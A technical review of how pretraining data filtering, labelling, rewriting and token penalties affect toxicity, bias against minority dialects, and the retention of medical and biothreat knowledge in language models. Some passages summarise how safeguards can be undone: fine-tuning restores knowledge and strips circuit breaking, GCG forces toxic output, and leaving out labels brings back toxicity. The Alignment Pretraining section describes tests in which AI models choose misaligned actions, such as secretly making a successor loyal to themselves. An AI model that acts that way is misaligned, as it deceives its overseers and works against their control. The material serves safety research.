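Labels are only as accurate as the classifier that assigns them. If 4% of a corpus is toxic and the classifier catches 80% of that, toxic text labelled as good makes up 0.8% of the corpus, and a model that imitates good text perfectly will reproduce it at about that rate. Filtering with the same classifier leaves the same toxic text in the corpus. False alarms do a different kind of harm. If the classifier wrongly rates a Black woman's comment as toxic, filtering removes an example of how she writes, while labelling trains the model to associate such comments with the bad label and avoid them whenever it is asked for good text. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against marginalised groups could affect their methods. Korbak and colleagues used a version of Detoxify trained on data built to reduce this kind of bias, though with their very low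 threshold, small scoring errors can more easily change a label.

Anyone who can add the non-toxic label to a prompt can add the toxic one instead, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their models would then generate toxic text. INST labels are ordinary words that any user can type. A company that serves a model over the internet can strip special tokens from users' input, but it can't do this for people who download the weights and run the model themselves. An attacker may not need the toxic label, because leaving out the non-toxic one brings back most of the toxicity.

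Labels also change the statistics of the text a model learns from. A model trained with a "good" or "bad" token before 99% of sentences will tend to generate those tokens, so Korbak and colleagues had to set their probability to zero during generation. Ordinary text without tokens also differs slightly from most of the training data, which is why they left some sentences unlabelled. Their labelled model also used a less varied vocabulary than the ordinary model. The "good" label steers the model towards whatever good text has in common, which may include blandness or a narrower range of topics as well as politeness.

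A long or hostile context can overpower a label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with the same weighted average as above. Without a label, whoever writes the context controls the model's guess about what kind of text it is in. A label should fix the guess, but in the schemes above it is in the same token stream as the rest of the text, so later text can still weaken its effect. In their design, one part of the model processes a separate list of desired and undesired properties for the coming passage. The part that generates text uses this list, but the text cannot change it. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model kept following its instructions under optimised adversarial prompts that defeated prompting and activation steering in comparable models.

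Their design also addresses the problem that developers must choose labels before training starts. A developer who labels only toxicity and later wants to control, say, medical advice has to pretrain again. Castillo and colleagues instead use 844 properties, which they derived by automatically analysing another model's activations. They hope that some combination of these will describe whatever a developer later wants to control.

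Harmfulness tags protect a model only if people run it with the special decoder. Someone who downloads the weights will normally use ordinary sampling, and under ordinary sampling, the model that saw tags from the start of pretraining wasn't the safest. Li, Tang and colleagues avoid this dependence by adding safety verdicts to the training text. A small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe, and an end-of-text marker follows every unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop by itself. Apart from the opening verdict on the user's request, though, the model gives each verdict only after writing the passage, so it stops only after an unsafe passage is already written.

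### The labelled baselines in the 4chan experiment

Li and colleagues compared their weakly steered 10% model with two labelling methods, MEDA and INST. The labels roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely lowered it on RealToxicityPrompts. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' own tests, they had cut toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts by about 60%.

Part of the difference may come from the version of MEDA used. Li and colleagues describe MEDA as giving each sentence its actual Perspective score, which is close to the exact-score variant that did much worse than two fixed values in the original study. The amount of training text also differs: the NVIDIA models trained on 190 to 300 billion tokens and the 4chan models on at most 26 billion.

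The choice of corpus could matter more than either. Labelling requires toxic text to label, and C4 alone contains roughly 100 million toxic tokens, about a ninth of the number in the 10% mixture. If the labelled models were trained on C4 alone, only the steered model benefited from the 4chan posts. A fair test would label the same mixture that the steered model was trained on. It would also steer the labelled model, which neither 2023 study tried, to find out whether learning from labels makes a model easier to steer away from toxicity.

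*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares plain, filtered and annotated pretraining at both 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, which gives it the kind of controls such a test needs. However, its annotations are written reflections on selected documents, and its filter removes harmful documents, so it is more relevant to how a model responds to harmful requests than to how politely it writes.

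## Do base models trained on filtered text need less correction?

A base model trained on filtered text writes less abuse than one trained on the same text unfiltered, so filtering helps a developer who does nothing further to reduce toxicity. This result holds across corpora, classifiers and model sizes, and human raters confirm it. Few studies test whether the filtered model is still less toxic after both models have had the same post-training. Two of them favour filtering, while the 4chan experiment favours adding toxic text.

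### How much does filtering lower the start?

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, all for the same number of steps. The table shows toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Perspective cut-off | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
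| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered toxicity probability on toxic prompts by 24 points, about half the 46-point drop from the strictest filter. Very few C4 documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, so most researchers would call nearly everything this filter removed non-toxic. A model may learn to be rude from mildly rude text, or the filter may have removed the kinds of pages where arguments start.

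Human raters mostly agreed with Perspective about which models were less toxic. At least three raters judged each of 300 continuations per model. Many of the remaining high Perspective scores were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The filtered models may therefore be even less toxic than the table suggests.

Welbl and colleagues reduced toxicity more by using a classifier to filter the outputs of their ordinary C4 model, trained without extra filtering, than by filtering the training data in any of the ways they tried. With the output filter, toxicity probability fell to 31% on toxic prompts and 5% on non-toxic ones. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), which steers generation with their linear toxicity classifier, did much worse than the strictest training filter, at 76% and 25%.

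The strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, made the model worse at predicting text. The model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A developer might welcome some of the increase on toxic documents, since a model that rarely writes abuse should also predict it poorly, but a model needs to predict abusive text to summarise or moderate it.

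Much of this loss may come from training on less text, whatever its content. In *IF-GUIDE* (NeurIPS 2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained several small models on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeated four times. For their filtered baseline, they replaced every example that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text. In the model with 1 billion parameters, filtering reduced toxicity probability from 59% to 36%. Perplexity on ordinary text improved slightly, from 18.7 to 18.6, while LAMBADA accuracy fell from 50.9% to 49.1%. Both capability tests used only passages that Detoxify rated as clearly non-toxic, so they wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at reading about abuse.

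Detoxify also scored the output, and by that measure the filter lowered toxicity probability by 40%. The reduction was 27% when measured with a second classifier, trained to recognise hateful statements without swear words.

### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a toxic document and keep the rest of its content. Maini and colleagues rewrote web pages before pretraining and measured compliance with harmful requests, whereas *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured toxicity.

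They started from a dataset of hate speech and had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite each statement politely. A smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on the original hate speech, indicated which words to avoid. At each token, the method measures how far apart the two models' predictions are, as a distance δ, and turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

A larger α means that the method suppresses more words and suppresses each of them harder. It picks the words that the hateful model favours most relative to the rewriter and lowers their scores, leaving the rest alone. The rewriter produces several versions of each statement at different sampling temperatures, and the method keeps the one with the best score on

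½(1 − toxicity) + ½(similarity to the original)

where Detoxify supplies the toxicity and a separate model measures similarity in meaning.

Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten statements and prompted them with ToxiGen. These are the results for the types of hate that the rewritten data covered:

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | MMLU accuracy |
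|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54% → 18% | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 59% → 16% | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 79% → 16% | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 59% → 13% | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

The drop in toxicity is large, and fine-tuning on arbitrary polite text doesn't explain it. When the rewriter worked from a prompt alone, without the hateful model, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability fell only to 48%. But the output became much less fluent and more repetitive. In GPT-2 XL's continuations, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

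Shao and colleagues present the method as a way to clean a corpus before training, but all four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary web text. The experiment therefore tests rewritten text as a correction for an unfiltered model and can't show what happens to a model that never saw the originals. The main results also include no further correction, so they don't test whether toxic text in pretraining leads to lower toxicity after later detoxification.

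Gehman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on clean text in 2020, and *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) studied the same approach in models of several sizes. Studies like these show how well an existing model responds to clean text, but they don't compare it with a model trained on clean text from the start.

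### Training against toxic tokens

IF-Guide, the method that Coalson and colleagues proposed, keeps the toxic text in the corpus but trains the model to avoid it. To find the responsible tokens, it uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training example x counted for more:

I(x, q) = −∇ log p(c | prompt)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here q is a prompt with a toxic continuation c, L(x) is the loss on training example x, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Roughly, the score is high if training on x also makes c more likely.

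This worked badly when used directly. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of training examples lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all examples lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. High-scoring documents were often full of punctuation and common words, so Coalson and colleagues subtracted each example's influence on harmless continuations and scored single tokens rather than whole documents. They selected tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with one neighbour on each side, starting with the documents where such tokens were most concentrated and stopping at 2% of the corpus.

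During pretraining, the model learns the other 98% normally and is penalised for predicting the selected tokens, a set T:

L = −Σ_{j∉T} log p(xⱼ) + λ Σ_{j∈T} log p(xⱼ)

The second sum reverses the usual objective, much like the unlikelihood training that greatly damaged Korbak and colleagues' model. The choice of tokens seems to determine how much damage this does. When Coalson and colleagues applied the same penalty to text selected by Detoxify, their 410-million-parameter model ended with a perplexity of 88, compared with 22 using IF-Guide's selection.

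For the 1-billion-parameter model, toxicity probability fell from 59% to 6.5%, far below the filtered model's 36%. Perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2, equivalent to a 0.17 rise in loss. Loss rose by only 0.04 for the 160-million-parameter model and by 0.26 for a model with the Llama 3.2 design. Coalson and colleagues think loss rose more for the larger models because they were trained on too little text.

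An ablation on the 410-million-parameter model suggests that toxic text is useful as a counterexample. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.30 when training skipped the selected tokens, and to 0.14 when it penalised them. A developer who had deleted the toxic text could not penalise it, so this is some support for keeping it, although for a different reason from the one behind the 4chan experiment.

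The penalty can also be applied after pretraining. Coalson and colleagues used it to fine-tune pretrained models, including Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, on up to 800 million more tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell to between a third and a sixth of its original level, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%. This is a better trade-off than the larger models got from the penalty during pretraining.

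### The same correction for both models

Welbl et al. and Coalson et al. also each applied the same corrections to filtered and unfiltered models. The table shows expected maximum toxicity. The C4 rows use the strictest filter, the Perspective API and toxic prompts. The OpenWebText rows use a 160-million-parameter model, Detoxify and a mixture of prompts. Because of these differences, only figures within the same row are comparable. RAD is reward-augmented decoding.

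| Corpus and correction | Unfiltered: before | Unfiltered: after | Filtered: before | Filtered: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, PPLM | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| C4, PPLM and output filter | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| OpenWebText, DPO | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| OpenWebText, RAD | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The filtered model ends up less toxic in every comparison. After DPO, its perplexity is also slightly lower than the unfiltered model's (26.2 against 26.5), but it scores about one point lower on LAMBADA.

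The proportional reductions in toxicity are more favourable to the idea that toxic text helps. RAD, which relies on an outside scorer, removed about 80% of the toxicity from both models. DPO, which depends more on what the model has learned, removed 38% from the unfiltered model and 31% from the filtered one. We would expect this difference if exposure to toxic text makes a model respond better to DPO, but the unfiltered model started out more toxic and was still much more toxic after DPO. PPLM, which uses the model's own activations, removed about 8% from each, although filtering weakened the classifier it steers by, lowering the classifier's F1 score from 0.78 to 0.73.

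Li and colleagues found the opposite. In the 4chan experiment, DPO lowered the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts by 5% and the 10% model's by 72%, and the 10% model ended with a far lower score. One likely reason is that Coalson and colleagues trained with Lee and colleagues' pairs of toxic and polite text, while the 4chan experiment used general feedback data. Explicit pairs can teach a model what to avoid. With general data, the model has to connect good behaviour with politeness by itself, which may require a clearer prior notion of abuse.

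Welbl and colleagues treat C4 as the standard corpus, while Li and colleagues use it as the clean corpus in their 4chan experiment. Welbl and colleagues removed text from C4 and Li and colleagues added to it, yet both report lower toxicity after correction. Both results could be right if C4 contains enough rude text for a model to learn to write it, but too little for the model to represent it clearly. In that case, a developer might improve on C4 by either filtering it or adding toxic text. Nobody has trained models across the whole range, from strict filtering to added forum posts, and given them all the same correction.

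Neither result in favour of filtering is secure. Coalson and colleagues tested filtering combined with DPO only on their smallest model, with one training run per corpus, and used the same classifier for filtering and grading. Welbl and colleagues used different classifiers to filter and grade the output, which is better, but they used the Perspective API both to filter the training data and to grade the output. They also don't report how PPLM affected each model's loss, so the models can't be compared at equal increases in loss. Still, no filtered model in either study ended up more toxic after detoxification than its unfiltered counterpart.

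The lower final toxicity is weak evidence about refusal. In the safe-only pretraining experiments, the model trained only on harmless text complied with harmful requests slightly more often after the same safety training.

### When the correction is missing or wears off

A lower start matters even if the 4chan result is right, because some users will run the model without the correction. Let u be the share of a model's output that comes from uncorrected use. The average toxicity is then

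T = u · T_base + (1 − u) · T_corrected

The clean model starts 14.9 points lower than the 10% model on RealToxicityPrompts and 8.1 points lower on ToxiGen. After correction, the 10% model is ahead. Setting the two averages equal gives the share of uncorrected use above which the clean model writes less toxic text overall:

| Correction | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 29% | 27% |
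| Weak ITI | 24% | 71% |
| DPO | 53% | 58% |

A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the prompt or the steering to every request, so u is close to zero and the 10% model is the better choice on these numbers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the prompt out, often without knowing that the developer recommended it. If many people run the model themselves, a quarter of all use could plausibly be uncorrected. DPO is safer in this respect because it changes the weights, so users can avoid it only if the developer also releases the base model.

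The same formula applies when later fine-tuning undoes part of the correction, if u stands for the share of each model's improvement that is lost. Assuming both models lose the same share, the 10% model stays ahead on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO only if it keeps at least 47% of its improvement. Li and colleagues want to strengthen a model's knowledge of toxicity because post-training only bypasses that knowledge. The same fact is equally a reason to worry about a base model that writes more abuse whenever the bypass fails.

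Coalson and colleagues found some evidence that DPO can be shallow. They took 426 prompts for which their 1-billion-parameter model predicted a toxic next word and read off the prediction at every layer. The DPO version behaved like the original until the last three layers, where it lowered the average probability of the toxic word from 0.16 to 0.13. They also used GCG to make their 410-million-parameter models produce specific toxic continuations. Success meant toxic output, unlike in the 4chan experiment's attack. DPO offered almost no protection against this attack, which succeeded on 39% to 43% of 100 prompts for the original and DPO models, compared with 22% for the IF-Guide model. They didn't attack the filtered models, so we don't know whether those models would keep their lower starting toxicity under attack.

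### Whose text does a filter remove?

The C4 filters hurt the models more on text about some groups than on text about others. Welbl and colleagues' model trained without the filters predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised loss more for actresses than for male actors, and more for marginalised ethnic groups than for European Americans. The largest rise was for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best.

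The dialect comparison used tweets in African-American English and in what researchers call White-aligned English. The unfiltered model already did worse on the African-American English tweets, with a loss of 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. Only 0.07% of C4 documents are in African-American English, so a filter that misclassifies the dialect as toxic removes part of a very small supply.

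Filtering cut toxicity probability from 72% to 22% with African-American tweets as prompts, and from 59% to 14% with White-aligned tweets. The remaining gap between the dialects may come from the classifier, because human raters found similar toxicity for both after filtering. However, they judged only 100 continuations in each setting.

Average loss can also hide a severe bias. Suppose a filter on the model's output accepts any text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues show that it can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than

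−(1/n) ln ε

per token. A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about actresses would have an ε of 0.01, and for a text of 100 tokens the bound is 0.046. Users would almost never see the model write about actresses, yet the loss would barely move.

Correcting the model later doesn't avoid these problems. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four corrections on GPT-2 medium, which was pretrained without a toxicity filter. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Another method, GeDi, uses a small second model to favour non-toxic words. As they increased its strength, the ratio of perplexity on African-American tweets to perplexity on White-aligned tweets rose from about 3 to almost 400.

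Raters also compared continuations from the corrected models with GPT-2's own. The corrected models did worse after prompts in African-American English than after prompts in White-aligned English, especially at staying on topic. Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and identity words with toxicity. Xu and colleagues warn that speakers may have to switch to another dialect to get good answers.

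In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran seven filters on English web pages from 2024 and counted the mentions of named people that each removed, using Wikidata to look up their gender and origin. The word list used to filter C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A classifier used for Dolma, the OLMo project's corpus, removed 0.9% and 0.3%. They conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers always remove women most, but the gap was small for the Perspective API at a strict cut-off of 0.8 (0.13% against 0.11%).

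Part of the gap comes from pages that many developers would remove on purpose, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The study also counts only people with a Wikidata entry and ignores dialect. It trains no models, so it can't show how much a model loses when these mentions are removed.

The choice of filter mattered a lot. The classifier used for the Pile flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, left in more than 90% of the toxic sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to repeat such a test.

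These studies put much of the blame on biased classifiers, which cause harm whether developers use them before or after pretraining. The harm is easier to undo after pretraining. A developer who finds that steering suppresses African-American English can turn the steering down the same day, but fixing a pretraining filter with the same fault requires adding the text back and training again. A direct comparison would use the same classifier to filter one model's corpus and to correct another model trained on unfiltered text, match the two on toxicity, and then measure how well each reads and writes the dialect.

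## Does the finding extend to dangerous knowledge and other unwanted text?

The finding extends only in part. Text about misbehaving AI systems had much the same effect as 4chan posts. It made base models choose worse actions, but after post-training those models behaved better than models trained without it. The pattern was different for technical knowledge. Models pretrained without text on biological threats stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after much further training, and a model that never saw medical words learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one. This is probably because a model can assemble rude text from ordinary words but can lack technical knowledge altogether.

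### Deleting documents or single tokens

A document-level filter keeps or deletes a whole page. A token-level filter marks individual words or pieces of words and leaves the rest of the page in place. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train were too small to show dangerous abilities.

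Medical text is scattered widely across the study's corpus, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, where only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The study's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical phrases in the pages it keeps.

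The researchers tried two kinds of token filter. Suppose a classifier marks the words "insert the catheter" in a sentence about a nurse's morning. With *loss masking*, the model reads the whole sentence, but training ignores its predictions for those three words, so it never learns to produce them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces the words, so the model never reads them. Removal makes the sentence less coherent, but masking lets the model learn something about the marked words from the surrounding text.

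To measure how much medicine a model had lost, Rathi and Radford compared its loss on medical articles with that of unfiltered models:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Here C_filtered is the computation spent on the filtered model, and C_unfiltered is what an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The larger figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model used only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, 61-million-parameter model in the series. This estimate follows from the training recipe, under which computation grows roughly with the square of model size.

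Other tests also indicate that the knowledge was mostly gone. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine, though token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

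### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

A developer might still want a model without medical knowledge to decline medical questions instead of inventing answers. The 4chan result suggests that this should be harder than for a model with medical knowledge, because the model has had less chance to learn what it must avoid.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to reply normally to ordinary instructions. They tested the models on new prompts of both kinds, using another language model to judge which replies were refusals. A model that has learned the right rule refuses the health questions and answers the rest.

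The table also includes a fine-tuning attack, which trained each model on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered one. The attack row gives the number of tokens this took relative to the number for RMU, an unlearning method meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

| Test | Token removal | Loss masking | Document filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens needed to restore medicine, relative to RMU | 13× | 3× | 1.5× |
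| Refusals of health questions | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Only slightly more common than refusals of ordinary instructions |
| Refusals of ordinary instructions | No notable increase | Almost none | Nearly as common as refusals of health questions |

Token filtering improved refusal training only when the model never read the medical words. Loss masking had little effect, and document filtering made refusal training worse because the model barely distinguished health questions from ordinary instructions when deciding whether to refuse.

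The failure of document filtering depends partly on the form of the refusals. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model seldom refused ordinary instructions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one. They repeated the refusal training for the sentence version with three random seeds, but they don't report repeating the pretraining.

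### Can a filtered model recognise what it hasn't learned?

A model has to recognise medical questions to refuse them. Rathi and Radford trained linear probes on the models' activations to classify tokens as medical or not. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew.

A harder test gave a different result. Probes on 61-million-parameter models had to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease, using papers from a medical archive. The token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered model and the document-filtered one. Their probes could identify a text as medical, but not which kind of medicine it was about.

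Rathi and Radford's explanation is that refusal training is easy for a filtered model because the model has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Toxicity is harder because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Almost any filter would leave "pig" and "disgusting" in the data, and whether a sentence is abusive depends on how it combines such words and whom it addresses.

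If this is right, the refusals come from unfamiliarity and not from any understanding of harm, so a developer couldn't easily teach such a model to answer questions about neurology and refuse those about infectious disease. The results also weaken the case that models are easier to control when they can recognize the unwanted material. At the smaller size, the document-filtered model had learned more about the divisions within medicine than the token-filtered ones, yet at the larger size the document-filtered model was the worst at learning when to refuse.

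### Removing text about biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* tested document filtering on a subject closer to real danger and on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues used a strong filter that deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialised biology words, about 8% of the pretraining text. In the last phase of training, a weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of their remaining text more than once.

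The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. In a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Some of the filtered models' remaining advantage on the multiple-choice version may therefore come from skill at taking tests.

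O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Refusal was again much less durable, since a little mathematics training was enough to bring back compliance in the safe-only pretraining experiments.

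The protection is still modest in absolute terms. The attack used less than 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle most to find good data, since WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions.

Filtering also didn't stop models from using information in their prompts. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in front of each question, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstracts this way and made it more resistant to prompts with worked examples. No defence worked when the attacker combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

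Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining, worked no worse on the filtered models, even though they had seen less of the unwanted material. If the 4chan pattern held for knowledge, circuit breaking should have worked worse on them. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't tune these models to follow instructions or teach them to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how easily they would learn to decline a question.

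### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied text about AI. Much of this text, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seek power. A model that learns from it how AI assistants behave might act the same way. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what developers and users intend.

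The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each and asked them to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the model designs its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The first model trained on unfiltered text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that mention AI or portray intelligent machines badly, about 9% of the total, and replaced them with other text. The other two trained on unfiltered text with about 1% machine-written documents added, which show AI systems in situations like those in the test. The AI systems behave badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

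The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The researchers wrote the extra documents to match the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

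Filtering out AI text helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even on questions the added documents didn't cover. Doing both worked about as well as only adding the examples. The comparison isn't quite even, since the added documents describe the same kind of choice as the one in the test, while the filter only removes text. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, so the model still learns what the bad option is, much as it does from the refusals and moral education in the Safety Pretraining project.

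Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, with or without the prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest, as Li and colleagues did for the 4chan result, that early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to target later.

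That parallel has limits. When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of base-model training, the models stayed more misaligned after post-training. The benefit may therefore require the unwanted text to come early, with plenty of ordinary training after it. Even where bad examples helped, good ones helped more. The model trained on examples of both the problem and good ways of handling it was the best of the four, before and after post-training.

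The evidence is limited because Tice and colleagues trained only one model per mixture. Their post-training data also mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous help, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test, so better-matched post-training might have narrowed the gaps. Including the good examples throughout pretraining lowered average accuracy on seven tests of general ability from 49% to 45%, while adding them only near the end lowered it by about half as much.

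### Manner against knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues proposed a distinction that would reconcile these results. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are *propensities*, which don't depend on precise information. A model may have to understand such behaviour to avoid it. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the training text, so a filter can keep a model from learning them.

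Toxicity also differs from dangerous knowledge in that a model can't avoid it by declining to discuss certain topics. A model can recognize a question about viruses by its subject and decline it, but abuse can come up in any conversation, including one where the user wants help replying to an insult.

If the distinction is right, filtering should remove knowledge more effectively than toxicity, and it seems to. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter deleted 78% of the documents in C4, and a model trained on the rest still wrote something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts. In *Deep Ignorance*, deleting about 8% of documents was enough to lower the model's score on one test of biological knowledge to the level of guessing.

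Model size probably affects the two kinds of filtering differently too. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical text became more effective as models grew. But in the NVIDIA experiments on toxicity labels, the topped-up filter lowered toxicity probability by 16% at 1.3 billion parameters and by 20% at 8.3 billion, a small change. The comparison is rough because toxicity probability and medical loss are very different measures, and a stricter toxicity filter might have given different results.

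The distinction also predicts that a filtered model should relearn toxicity quickly and knowledge slowly. *Deep Ignorance* confirms the prediction about knowledge. The prediction about toxicity hasn't been tested as well, because none of the toxicity studies measured how much abusive text it takes to make a filtered model as toxic as an unfiltered one.

Some results don't divide neatly into knowledge and propensities. Document filtering removed much of the model's medical knowledge, yet it made refusal training less effective, as one would expect for a propensity. The model had still read medical words scattered through other pages, so it may have known the subject too well to refuse just because it was unfamiliar, but not well enough to recognise it reliably. If so, partial removal would be worse for refusal training than removing everything or nothing, which matters because real filters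 always miss something.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that removing a whole area of science or engineering from the training data makes safeguards more durable, but that removing a niche scientific topic or toxic text doesn't. A model that knows most of virology can probably learn a narrow missing topic quickly. The amount of surrounding knowledge a filter removes may therefore matter as much as whether it targets knowledge or manner. The review's conclusion about toxicity isn't independent evidence, though, because it cites Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment and the Safety Pretraining project.

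There is a theoretical version of the same point in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). Suppose a filter removes a share ρ of the harmful samples D_H before training produces the parameters Θ. When ρ reaches 1,

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, so the parameters carry no trace of the deleted samples. But this doesn't determine how fast the model would learn the material later. Safe text can teach features that make the harmful task easy to pick up, and two models equally ignorant of a subject can differ in how quickly they learn it. At the other extreme, with nothing filtered, later training can still suppress what the model learned. Ignorance and control are separate properties, whatever the unwanted text is about.

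### Studies that compare the two directly

The most direct comparison concerns unlearning after pretraining. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes an attempt to use a method like RMU, which researchers designed for removing knowledge, on toxicity. RMU fine-tunes the model to minimise

L = L_F + αL_R

The first term, L_F, pushes the model's activations on unwanted text towards a fixed random direction, so that later layers can't extract useful information from them. The second, L_R, keeps the model's activations on harmless text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms. RMU usually does this at a single layer. The results were poor for toxicity, and the researchers switched to an objective that acts on several layers, because toxicity is spread across them.

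This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that DPO reduces toxicity through small shifts in neurons throughout the network. It also supports the idea that models store manner and knowledge differently. But it tests removal from a finished model, so it can't show what happens when the text is left out of pretraining.

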